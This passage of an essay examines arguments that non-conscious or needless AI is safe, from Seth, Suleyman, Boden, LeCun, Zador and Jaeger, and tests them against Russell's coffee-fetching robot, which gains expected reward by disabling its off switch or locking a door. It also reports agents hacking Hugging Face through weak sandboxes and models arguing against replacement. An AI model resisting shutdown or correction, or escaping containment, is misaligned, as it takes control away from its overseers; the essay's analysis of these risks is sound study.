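Seth brings up alignment when he considers machines that really are conscious. Such a machine might have interests and values beyond those its designers gave it, which "further complicates the already complicated" problem of alignment. Alignment would therefore still be a problem if machines felt nothing, though without this added complication. Part of the complication is moral, because if a conscious machine's interests count, people might do wrong by overriding them even when they are able to. In a footnote, Seth mentions a possible solution from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suggested building AI as a wise oracle with no interests or agency of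 its own.

So the risk is somewhat lower if machines are not conscious, because that removes one possible source of conflict. But Seth sees another danger, which he thinks is almost certain: people will feel that machines are conscious whether they are or not. He compares this to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads on the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even after the viewer has measured them. Similarly, an engineer who knows how a chatbot works may be unable to stop feeling that it is conscious.

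People who feel that a chatbot cares about them may follow its bad advice or tell it things they should keep private. Seth also sees no good way to treat a machine that seems to suffer. Looking after it diverts concern from humans and animals that can really be hurt, but learning to ignore it may make people callous toward real suffering.

Seth connects machine consciousness to control most directly in the Noema essay. He warns that if people grant rights to AI systems, they may be unable to turn them off, "even if they act against our interests." He applies this to machines that only seem conscious as well as to machines that are. The warning makes little sense for the first group unless an unconscious machine can act against human interests, in which case its lack of feeling doesn't make it safe. People who assume an AI system is harmless because it isn't alive would also be misjudging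 it, and they would have less reason to preserve their ability to turn it off.

### Suleyman's use of the idea

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and moved to Microsoft in 2024. In his August 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, he warned of "seemingly conscious AI", which would give the impression of being a person without being one. PC Gamer's *Microsoft's CEO of artificial intelligence believes advocating for rights, model welfare* quotes him as saying that such a system will exist only if somebody builds it by combining abilities that engineers largely know how to produce already. Jackson (2025) reports in *Microsoft AI CEO Warns That Treating Models as Conscious is 'Dangerous'* that Suleyman also called the idea of giving AI systems moral consideration, or "model welfare", dangerous because it would feed delusions and dependence.

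Suleyman added a biological argument that November, when he told CNBC that only biological beings can be conscious. He argued that people have rights because they can suffer, and that an AI model merely simulates suffering. His claim is much more confident than any Seth makes. Seth thinks that anyone who claims to know for sure how to create or avoid artificial consciousness is overstepping. The two agree about the dangers of machines that seem conscious, and Seth names Suleyman among the AI leaders who have begun to notice them.

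In 2026, Suleyman criticized a competitor, Anthropic. Its published "constitution", which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave, leaves open whether Claude has experiences. Suleyman called such speculation "really, really dangerous", as Roth reported in *Microsoft AI head calls out Anthropic for acting like Claude is conscious*. eWeek's *Microsoft CEO Claude Consciousness Speculation 'Dangerous'* gives one of his reasons: Claude may have absorbed ideas about itself because Anthropic wrote them into its instructions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company doesn't know whether its models are conscious.

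Suleyman's complaint about Claude would apply even if Claude felt nothing. If a model learns from its training documents to describe itself as having interests, it may also learn to act as though it had them, even if the documents were not meant to teach that. For example, it might argue against its own replacement.

### Microsoft's demand for control

While denying that machines can be conscious, Suleyman also promised to keep them under control. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025), he asked what kind of AI the world really wants as it approaches superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance. According to Digital Watch's summary, *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*, his answer was systems that are subordinate and controllable. A month later, he told an interviewer that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system with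 "the potential to run away from us", as Bloomberg reported in *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025).

Microsoft released a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation on September 14, 2026. Gibson (2026) reports in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* that it sets behavioral limits for Microsoft's in-house MAI models. The draft is 37 pages long, will guide model development from 2027, and aims to keep people in meaningful control of the development of superintelligence, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Suleyman told Reuters that it was a constitution of sorts for future models, in an interview published by Deccan Chronicle as *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

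A machine can be dangerous without feeling anything, so it is consistent to hold that machines aren't conscious and that people must be able to stop them. Denying consciousness even makes strict control easier to defend, because shutting down an unconscious system wrongs nobody. If Suleyman is wrong about consciousness, the same control would be just as useful for safety but could require people to do something cruel. Biology can't provide the control itself, because a machine might prevent people from switching it off even when doing so would be right.

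Microsoft's risk procedures don't depend on whether a model is conscious. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the company keeps a list of high-risk capabilities, works out how each could lead to harm, and uses the results to plan its tests. It also looks for risks not yet on the list, partly through open-ended red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

Suleyman's August 2025 essay is harder to reconcile with this. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, he dismissed the fear that runaway self-improvement or deception could emerge "without design intent" as "an unhelpful and simplistic anthropomorphism". He could say that his later pledge concerns systems somebody has deliberately given dangerous abilities, but no developer sets out to build a model that will escape its control, so the pledge matters mainly because training might produce one by accident. The chess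 engine's undesigned preference for the c-file shows that this worry doesn't depend on imagining a humanlike machine.

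## Margaret Boden, Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador on machines without needs or survival instincts

Unlike Searle and Seth, who started from consciousness, the philosopher of AI Margaret Boden started from needs. Boden, who helped set up a pioneering cognitive science program at the University of Sussex, argued in 2018 that a computer has no living body to maintain, so nothing matters to it and it will not want to take over. A year later, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador also argued that AI would not want to take over, but their reason was that natural selection gave animals the drives to survive and dominate, and AI never went through it.

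### Boden on bodies and needs

Boden made her case in a lecture at Cambridge in June 2018, and Aeon magazine published an adapted version that August. *Robot says* (Boden, 2018) begins with John Marcher, the main character of a Henry James novella. Marcher believes that something sets him apart from everyone else, but he doesn't know what. He finally learns that nobody has ever really mattered to him, not even the friend he has dutifully helped for years. Boden remarks that this sets him apart from other people but not from AI systems, for which nothing matters.

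Her explanation is that living creatures have to find resources to go on existing. According to *Robots won't take over the world*, the Michael Dukakis Institute's summary of the essay, she traces this from general needs such as food, warmth and sleep down to particular hormones and neurotransmitters. A computer's goals come from people, and achieving those goals satisfies no need in the computer. Boden called such goals "empty of feeling". The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025) quotes her as writing that robots "certainly won't want to" take over.

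Boden still thought AI could do harm. *Cold equations in the care vacuum* quotes a passage in which she writes that relying too much on computer "carers", none of which can really care, would betray the dignity of the people in their charge.

Boden had worked out what counts as a living body nearly twenty years earlier. *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (Boden, 1999) separates three meanings of "metabolism". The weakest is dependence on energy, which applies to any running program, since it stops without power. The second requires each individual to have its own supply of energy to power its behavior. A longer version of the paper (Boden, 1998) gives the example of Elmer and Elsie, two robot "tortoises" that Grey Walter built around 1950, which moved around on electric power and stopped every so often to recharge their batteries. The strongest meaning, the one biologists use, requires an organism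 to use energy and matter to build and repair its own body, which the tortoises did not do.

Boden concludes that, by this strictest standard, no computer simulation is alive. Robots of the kind engineers were then planning would not be alive either, and strictly speaking they don't even have bodies. She applies the standard to *Creatures*, a computer game whose pets had a simulated chemistry of 255 substances. Some players mourned when a pet died, but the pets had no actual glucose or metabolism. She allows that people might one day build something with an exotic chemistry that really metabolizes, and that it might well deserve to count as alive.

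Boden's idea of metabolism is close to autopoiesis, but she rejects Maturana and Varela's claim that all living things have knowledge. So in her view, having a metabolism isn't enough to have a mind. The 1999 paper is about what life is, and she needed the further argument about needs and feelings to reach a conclusion about what machines will do. She made that conclusion harder to reach by writing in the 1998 version that robots without metabolism are "in a significant sense autonomous", especially if engineers have evolved them automatically over thousands of generations.

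Even Elsie, which returns to its charger when its battery runs low, has only a functional goal, like a thermostat, and doesn't need anything in Boden's strict sense. The writer Peter Hankins raised a broader objection soon after the lecture. He agreed that no current computer has anything quite like human motivation, but he thought Boden had not properly considered whether robots might do bad, out-of-control things without motives, or without caring what happens. He pointed out that learning systems were already prone to reward hacking, and imagined a self-driving car that achieves its goal of avoiding collisions by forcing every other car off the road.

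Boden came close to granting this herself. Interviewed for *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence* (2018), she said robots won't take over because they won't be intelligent enough and because they don't want anything, so they do what people designed them to do. But she added that in solving the problems people give them, "they might come up with solutions which don't suit us". Hankins's car is an example. Her remaining defense is that machines won't be intelligent enough for such solutions to amount to a takeover. That is a prediction about ability, and it needs support from outside biology.

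The psychiatrist David Silbersweig also disagreed with Boden. The Dukakis Institute's summary quotes him as saying that complex machines might come to have a meaningful kind of subjective experience, and if he is right, Boden's premise is false. Hankins's objection is more useful for judging risk because it applies even if the premise is true.

### LeCun and Zador on evolution

LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and was at Facebook when he and Zador wrote *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American. They argue that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They find this confusion natural because our primate ancestors used intelligence to gain rank and leave more offspring. But they say intelligence is only the ability to gain and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and doesn't supply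 the goal. Natural selection built a survival instinct into the nervous systems of even the simplest animals. AI did not evolve this way, so LeCun and Zador think its intelligence can serve whatever goals people give it.

They support this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy. Orangutans are mostly solitary, and the females don't seek dominance, though males sometimes fight over them. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

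The animals are decent evidence that intelligence doesn't automatically bring a desire for power, but Bostrom agrees with that. The claim that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set is close to his orthogonality thesis, and his argument for danger relies on instrumental convergence, which doesn't require a desire for power. A female orangutan's lack of interest in rank is weak evidence about how a planner would act if somebody could interrupt its goal.

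Unlike Boden's argument, LeCun and Zador's would also cover conscious machines, since they ask why even a sentient AI would want to take over. But their argument depends on the history of AI, and it would weaken if AI systems came under selection for survival, which some researchers think is already happening. Boden's argument would still apply to a program selected for survival, as long as the program had no metabolism.

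LeCun and Zador expect AI to lead to weapons, job losses and greater inequality, and they mention "unknown unknowns". But they write that even in the worst case, the robots will remain under human command.

Steven Pinker had made a similar argument in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In *We're told to fear robots*, an adapted extract in Popular Science, he compares the fear of AI to a worry that jet planes, having outflown eagles, will start seizing cattle. He argues that human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals because natural selection is competitive, and that a designed system need not have them. Pinker also dismisses the worry that an AI would follow its instructions so literally that the result is disastrous, since he considers interpreting a speaker's intent part of intelligence. This fits badly with his own distinction between thinking and wanting, because an AI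 could understand what its user meant and still choose its actions by some other measure.

### The coffee-fetching robot

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments. A transcript of the thread appeared on *LessWrong* as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. One commenter raised instrumental convergence, using the example of a system told to make money on the stock market. Stuart Russell then restated the point as a toy Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent's actions and chance together determine which state comes next, and some outcomes bring a reward.

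In Russell's model, the robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human may switch the robot off along the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. To use invented numbers, suppose a delivered coffee is worth 1, anything else is worth 0, and there is a 10 percent chance that the human switches the robot off. If the robot allows this, its expected reward is 0.9. If it presses the button, it is certain to deliver the coffee, and its expected reward is 1. The best plan for fetching coffee therefore includes pressing the button. Even if the chance of being switched off were only one in a thousand, pressing would still be better, because the expected reward without pressing would be 0.999. Russell pointed out that he had put no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct into the model.

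He called this a simple mathematical observation. It is, but the result needs all of the following assumptions:

- The robot selects the plan with the highest expected reward.
- Its model of the world includes the human, the switch, and the fact that a robot that is off delivers no coffee.
- It has some action that will prevent the shutdown, and the action costs less than it gains.
- Its reward counts coffee and nothing else, and the robot treats that reward as fixed and certain.
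- The coffee is still undelivered.

The argument doesn't depend on metabolism or ancestry. But if any of these assumptions is false, the robot may not press the button. Suppose pressing it takes effort worth 0.05 of a coffee. Pressing then yields 0.95, which is still more than the 0.9 from leaving the human alone. But if the chance of a shutdown is only 1 percent, leaving the human alone yields 0.99, so the robot does that. In general, pressing is better when the chance of a shutdown multiplied by the value of the coffee is greater than the value of the effort.

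This also gives some support to LeCun's later remark in the thread that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired ones. In the original example, staying on is worth only a tenth of a coffee to the robot, so a small penalty would deter it from doing so. An animal's fear of death doesn't normally shrink like this when the animal has little left to do.

A toy model can't show how common such situations are, either. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, complains in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* that confusion "hangs thick in the air". He thinks the participants should have discussed how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, given their beliefs about the agent's possible objectives, or how likely a system is to learn to seek power.

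### Could designers simply fix the problem?

Zador doubted that disabling the human would be the best plan outside Russell's model, because other people might retaliate or build protector robots. If that stopped the coffee robot a quarter of the time, pressing the button would be worth 0.75, and the robot would do better to leave the human alone. Zador said a robot too powerful for retaliation to matter would have plenty of other ways to stay on, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. These alternatives make killing less likely, but Russell replied that people are also trying to avoid a robot that nobody can ever switch off. A less powerful coffee robot could also keep people from its off switch by locking the kitchen door, and would get its full reward of 1.

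One of LeCun's answers was that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, so its owner can turn it off then. That is correct for a single errand. But suppose the robot's job is to bring one cup every morning for a year, and each morning there is a 1 percent chance that somebody will switch it off for good before it delivers. It will deliver about 96 cups on average if it allows this, and 365 if it prevents it. Long-running jobs like this are among the most useful a capable machine could do.

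LeCun put more weight on safeguards. He thought people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a superintelligent machine with an open-ended objective and no safeguard terms, which he compared to building cars without brakes. In the example, a designer could subtract 10 points for harming a person, so pressing the button would be worth −9 instead of 1. That term is enough to remove the behavior Russell described, but not the locked door, which harms nobody and still earns 1. The designer would need another term for that, and another for any other workaround the robot finds. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there were too many such caveats to write each one into the objective. He added that people have strong incentives to make money from AI before it is safe enough.

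LeCun accepted that designers would miss things, and he wanted a way to add terms to the objective as problems appeared. He expected this to be easier than governing people, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, whereas laws and education only influence a person from outside. That is an advantage only if the machine can't interfere. If the coffee robot predicts that its owner is about to reprogram it to make tea, it expects no coffee reward afterwards, so it has the same reason to prevent the change as to prevent a shutdown.

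Russell instead proposed that we stop building machines that treat a fixed objective as certain. In a modified version of the coffee example, the robot estimates an 80 percent chance that its owner is better off with the coffee, worth 1, and a 20 percent chance that the coffee would do harm, worth −10. The owner will switch the robot off only in the harmful case. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.8, while disabling it is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10, or −1.2. The robot does better by letting the owner decide, without needing a separate rule about off switches. This works only while the robot remains unsure and the owner usually judges correctly. If the robot became certain, rightly or wrongly, that the coffee was good, it would no longer have a reason to defer.

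LeCun and Russell also disagreed about a real case, Facebook's choice of objectives for its software. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell answered that this proved his point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun saw the change as a routine correction that every complex system needs. Both descriptions are fair. People corrected the objective, and the software couldn't stop them, but by then it had been optimizing for the original objective on a huge scale.

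If all else failed, LeCun thought, people could physically attack a rogue machine or build a second one to neutralize it. He said the second machine would win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialized machines always beat general ones. Yoshua Bengio took Russell to be worried that the defensive machine could also be misaligned, and would be armed. LeCun also suggested using equally capable AI to set the objectives, somewhat like the discriminator used to train an image generator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. Bengio replied that discriminators tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against a fixed one goes wrong.

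Bengio summarized the disagreement as one about whether people could handle misaligned values. He guessed that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success and that Russell was not, given that human survival was at stake. Hardly anything in this part of the thread is about evolution, and by then LeCun and Zador's reassurance depended on people's engineering skill.

### LeCun's position in 2025 and 2026

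In 2019 LeCun also argued that there was little reason to worry because essentially no AI system was autonomous. He said this was because developers trained each system in advance, and it then did its task without regard to the objective. He knew of no good design for a machine that could invent new strategies for reaching an objective in the real world.

LeCun has since left Meta (formerly Facebook) and founded AMI Labs to work on something close to that. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss LeCun's plan for systems with a "world model", which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. Someone specifies a target state, and the system searches for a series of actions that will reach it. LeCun has no doubt that machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in all domains, but he says "we will still be their boss".

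Such a system could satisfy Russell's assumptions about planning, so its safety depends on the guardrails. By October 2025 LeCun was describing future AI as objective-driven and "safe by construction", with guardrails built in, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. He compared the risk to that of flying, which careful engineering and regulation have made small. Building the guardrails into the planner should make them harder to evade than rules a chatbot has learned from examples. But the planner would still apply them only as its designers wrote them, and only to the results its world model predicts. The problem with the locked kitchen door lies in what the designers wrote.

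The two researchers who shared the Turing Award with LeCun have become more worried. Bengio now warns about AI's potential for self-preservation and deception, though Fortune (2026) reported in January that his own research had made him more optimistic about a technical solution. Geoffrey Hinton had said of chatbots that "they want to survive like we do", the kind of claim that Boden and LeCun reject. When a reporter for Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) asked if he thought the chatbot Claude had a survival instinct, Hinton instead cited instrumental convergence, which requires no such instinct.

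LeCun had not changed his mind by October 2026. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was equally unconcerned about a recent series of incidents with rogue AI agents. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents, acting on their own, had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. LeCun said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked, and blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. He considers such incidents totally preventable.

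He may be right about that, and his explanation doesn't depend on a survival instinct. But Russell's robot also does exactly what people asked. In his 2019 argument, LeCun assumed that people able to build powerful AI would be competent enough to add working safeguards, but now he was saying that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity.

Less than two weeks later, in Seoul, he called an AI takeover science fiction. Park (2026), in the Korean report *Yann LeCun: "AI rule over humanity is science fiction"*, quotes him as saying that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity and that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He also argued that AI will improve gradually across many fields, so no superhuman system will appear suddenly. Gradual progress would give engineers time to find and repair faults, as they did with early jets.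 Bengio had already questioned this in his last comment of 2019, arguing that as systems become more powerful, each mistake does more harm and leaves less time to react.

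## Johannes Jaeger on why algorithms are not agents

Boden argued that machines lack needs, and LeCun and Zador argued that they lack an evolutionary past. Johannes Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher in Vienna, argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2024) that a physical system can have goals of its own only if it manufactures itself, as every cell does and no computer program does. He therefore considers the term "AI agent" a misnomer. He also thinks that today's methods will almost certainly not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that public debate should be about the harm existing tools can do.

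Jaeger argues that organisms differ from algorithms in three ways. Organisms make themselves, their "hardware" and "software" are inseparable, and most of the problems they face are ill-defined.

### How a cell manufactures itself

Jaeger starts from autopoiesis, the cell's continuous production of itself, and explains it using the idea of a constraint. A constraint channels a process but does not change while the process runs. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a chemical reaction and emerges intact. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, add the example of blood vessels, which direct oxygen and nutrients around the body but stay much the same while blood flows through them.

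Constraints wear out over longer periods, so something has to keep producing them. A system has organizational closure when each of its constraints helps produce at least one other and also depends on at least one other for its own production. Jaeger illustrates this with a cycle in a free-living cell:

1. **Synthesis:** The cell's metabolism builds large molecules, including proteins and fats. A new protein is a chain that can't do its job yet.
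2. **Internal milieu:** The chain folds into its working shape, and fats and proteins assemble into membranes, only because the cell keeps its internal conditions within narrow limits.
3. **Membrane transport:** Those conditions last only because proteins in the membrane regulate how nutrients and salts come in and how waste goes out.

Synthesis and folding also produce the membrane and its transport proteins, which closes the cycle. If transport fails, the internal conditions drift, new enzymes no longer fold properly, synthesis slows down, and the cell can't replace the failed transport proteins. A cell with this kind of closure still has to take in food and energy. A candle flame also keeps itself going by drawing in fuel and air, but it lacks closure because it doesn't make its own wick.

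According to Jaeger, this organization gives a cell its primary goal, to go on existing, without anyone having to set it. An agent must also act on its surroundings, as a bacterium does when it swims toward food. None of this requires consciousness or even a nervous system. An algorithm, by contrast, gets its instructions, data and objectives from people. Jaeger accepts that the training of language models makes the objective very indirect, but he still thinks that whatever an algorithm does, it does for a true agent, such as its programmer.

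Jaeger clearly explains how a cell's goals differ from a program's, but where a goal comes from doesn't determine what a system will do to achieve it. He accepts that algorithms can have purposes, choose among tasks without direct human intervention, and use models of the physical world. Stuart Russell describes a robot whose only goal, given to it by a person, is to fetch coffee. The robot needs little more than the abilities Jaeger accepts to have a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't fetch coffee if it is switched off.

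### Hardware, software and ill-defined problems

Seth observed that brains don't separate into software and hardware as computers do, and Jaeger argues the same about single cells. He compares them with the Turing machine, an idealized computer in which a head reads and writes symbols on a tape. People often compare DNA to the tape and DNA-reading enzymes to the head. Jaeger points out that in a cell, the tape helps make the head, because DNA specifies the enzymes that read it. Those enzymes work only after folding in conditions that the whole cell maintains. He describes the cell's hardware and software as distinct but inseparable parts of one process.

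Jaeger infers that algorithms will remain in a "symbolic realm" and rely on people to mediate their effects on the world. Partly for this reason, he calls unaligned AGI running free outside its intended environment "an extremely unlikely scenario". He notes that an algorithm can affect the world through its users or through a robot's moving parts if somebody supplies the connection. But developers now routinely supply such connections. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't need to build hardware, because people had already connected the computers the agents used. A program's dependence on human-built interfaces protects people only if they restrict those interfaces.

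Jaeger takes the distinction between small and large worlds from the statistician Leonard Savage. Chess is a small world, where the rules define every possible position and what counts as winning. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, so they have to work out what the problem is before they can solve it. *Naturalizing relevance realization*, a later paper Jaeger co-wrote, claims that algorithms can't identify or solve any problem that the rules of their small world don't already contain, at least implicitly. On the podcast Brain Inspired, Jaeger treats judging which problems are worth solving as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI.

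Roli and colleagues argue for this using affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to an agent with goals. An engine block is meant to drive a car, but someone could also use it as a paperweight or crack coconuts on its corners. Nobody could list all its possible uses in advance, and nobody could deduce from its use as a paperweight that it will crack a coconut. An algorithm works only with the categories its designers or its training gave it, so in their view it can't discover a new use. They say a robot that needed to open a coconut might knock it against the engine block by accident, but wouldn't know that "hard and sharp" was the property to look for.

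The weak step is from "nobody can list the uses" to "no algorithm can find them". Nobody can list every English sentence either, but a short set of grammatical rules can generate endless new ones. Roli and colleagues agree that a program could work out that an engine block can crack a coconut if it were given the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. A language model's training text contains many facts of this kind. Roli and colleagues would reply that the use was already implicit in the facts the program had, so finding it doesn't count as discovering a new affordance. But a person who thinks of this use also relies on knowing about corners and coconuts. And if everything an algorithm works out counts as something it implicitly had already, the claim that algorithms never discover anything new places no limit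 on what they can do.

### Can a computer simulate a cell?

Jaeger also cites the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued in *Life Itself* (1991) that no computer could fully simulate an organism. Rosen described an organism with three functions. Metabolism, f, turns nutrients A into the cell's products B, so B = f(A). A second function, Φ, produces and repairs the metabolism by making f out of B, so f = Φ(B). But Φ also needs a producer, which would need its own, and this regress could go on forever. Rosen ended it by having B, which the cell has already made, produce Φ from f, so Φ = B(f). Each function is then the product of another, an arrangement he called closure to efficient causation. He argued that a computer would have to represent B's different roles as separate parts, each needing its own producer, so the regress would return.

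Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, reply that the loop is computable. They write it in lambda calculus, a notation for computation in which the same expression can be a function, an input or an output. Substituting Rosen's third equation into his second gives f = (B(f))(B), which defines f in terms of itself. Lambda calculus has a standard operator, Y, for such definitions. For any expression M, YM = M(YM), so f = YM satisfies any definition of the form f = M(f). Rosen's regress becomes ordinary recursion, and a programmer could in principle write three programs that each write the next.

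Mossio and colleagues claim only that a computer can simulate the loop, not that such programs would be alive. They agree with Rosen that a computer can't physically reproduce the loop, because no program manufactures the computer it runs on. They also suggest that a fuller definition of life might not be computable. Gatherer and Galpin (2013), in *Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra*, have since expressed the loop in another formal language. Rosen's defenders, including A. H. Louie, maintain that his critics have misunderstood the proof.

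Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, raises a problem for using Rosen's proof to defend enactivism. The proof assumes that a model of a living system can leave out change over time and the system's material, which enactivists reject. The assumption about material should also trouble Jaeger, since his argument about hardware and software depends on the cell's functions being inseparable from its physical parts. Antikythera's *Survival* defends the opposite view, that life is inherently computational, because anything that constructs itself and keeps evolving new forms must include a full Turing machine.

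Roli and colleagues interpret Rosen more modestly. They take him to mean that every formal model of an organism leaves out some of the organism's possible behavior, although someone can always extend the model to include what it missed. They compare this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which showed that number theory has gaps but left it usable. This version may well be true, but it has little bearing on risk, because it limits how completely a program can copy an organism, not what else the program can do. A chess engine, for example, can beat a grandmaster while copying very little of one.

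### Goals as part of the definition

Jaeger takes his definition of general intelligence from a 2020 book by Herbert Roitblat. The definition has seven parts: reasoning, solving problems, learning, using common sense, setting and adjusting one's own goals, dealing with ambiguous or ill-defined situations, and finding new ways to represent what one knows. Jaeger thinks algorithms can properly do only the first three.

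Jaeger's argument relies heavily on including goals in the definition of general intelligence. In his view, only a self-manufacturing system can set intrinsic goals. Current AI doesn't manufacture itself, so it lacks general intelligence, however well it performs. A machine could outdo every human scientist, general and politician in pursuit of a goal somebody had given it and still not qualify. By Bostrom's definition, which covers only skill, the same machine would be superintelligent. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, February 2026) criticized a commentary in Nature which had announced that AGI was already here because language models met the standard people use for one another. Jaeger could accept the commentary's entire account of what a model can do and still deny that it is AGI.

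The other three abilities that Jaeger denies to algorithms are common sense, handling ambiguity and seeing a problem in a new way. These are forms of competence, so whether machines have them has to be tested and doesn't follow from the definition. If machines lacked all three, people would have a real advantage in any messy conflict, and that would be a good reason to worry less.

The word "agency" raises the same difficulty. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) define it as the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents. They say developers increasingly rely on AI systems having some degree of it. A program that books flights and sends emails has some agency by their definition and none by Jaeger's, but it can book the wrong flight whichever definition is used.

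### From agency to policy

Roli and colleagues conclude that fears of AGI as a threat to human survival are "greatly exaggerated", since no machine of the present kind will want to replace us. They still consider regulation urgent and expect the real danger to come from the social effects of narrow systems. They say that Facebook, not Skynet (the rogue computer network in the *Terminator* films), will probably kill us. They also say that an AGI able to choose its own goals would "by definition" not be aligned with human interests. That doesn't follow, because a person who chooses her own goals can choose ones that other people share.

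Jaeger doesn't conclude that alignment is unnecessary. He calls adjusting these powerful tools to human needs an urgent and tremendous practical problem, and he wants politics and better design to solve it. He also wants people to be able to tell algorithms apart from real agents, and quotes Daniel Dennett's comparison of "counterfeit people" to counterfeit money. But he thinks discussion of AI should be about current narrow tools rather than the remote prospect of true artificial agents.

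Jaeger's advice to concentrate on current tools leaves out a third possibility, a tool that lacks agency in his sense but acts for days without supervision. He says that language models will always be narrow, however astonishing their imitations become, so a model that works this way still counts as a narrow tool. Read literally, his advice would now include studying whether such systems work around their instructions or resist correction, which is much of what alignment researchers do. His paper discourages that work only if the reader assumes that narrow tools can't behave this way, and his biological argument doesn't establish that.

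Soto and Sonnenschein, who attribute any harm from AI entirely to human designers and users, have a stricter test for agency: an agent must change its surroundings for its own benefit, by its own standards, and must be able to fail by those standards. When an AI system seems to succeed, they ask whether the system or its creator judges the success. They also hold that agency can't be separated from the particular material of living things, whereas a hammer can be made of anything hard enough. They conclude that only cells and the organisms made of them are agents.

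Viruses fail their test, because a virus does nothing until a host cell copies it. Soto and Sonnenschein say that viruses only appear to have agency. But viruses have killed enormous numbers of people, and new strains get past the immunity people have built up. So something can fail the strictest biological test for agency and still do great harm that people struggle to stop. The comparison doesn't show that AI will behave like an epidemic, because language models, unlike viruses, did not evolve through natural selection.

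### The forecast in 2026

Jaeger expects algorithms to beat people at strategy games, complicated planning, and long, intricate mathematical proofs. Algorithms have since become much better at mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science. The result implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is as hard as some of the hardest problems computer scientists know.

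Jaeger can answer that this was a well-defined problem, because people had stated the conjecture precisely in 2002 and software can check whether a proof is correct. That answer is consistent with his 2024 paper but harder to reconcile with the one he wrote with Roli and Kauffman, where they used mathematics as an example of creativity that goes beyond algorithms. They quoted Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem and compared his work to stumbling through dark rooms until he found each light switch, and they wrote that the insight itself "is not algorithmic".

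In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the AI proof invents a completely new construction. Either the machine had an insight, so algorithms can have insights, or it found a new construction without one. Either way, the fact that a problem calls for insight is no longer a reason to expect that a machine can't solve it.

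The mathematician Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that proofs were always the residue of mathematics and that its real product is human understanding. This may be right about why mathematics matters to people, but anyone assessing what AI could do has to count the proofs too, because a machine that can produce them can also use them.

A better test of Jaeger's view is research in which nobody has defined what a good answer looks like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished machine learning papers to a separate AI agent running on the model Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data a model receives have changed in character. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the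 model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

The researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers found that the agents' first ideas resembled their own. But the agents dropped those ideas after small tests on made-up or hand-picked data. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches to detection, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and spent most of the remaining time writing a paper to argue that no such method could work. The agents' own AI reviewers kept finding serious faults, many of which the human experts also found, but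 the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

These failures resemble what Jaeger's theory predicts. The agents did well when the next step was clear and badly when they had to decide whether they were still working on the right problem. The cost sharpens the contrast, since Collas reports that AI has been solving long-open mathematical problems for a few thousand dollars.

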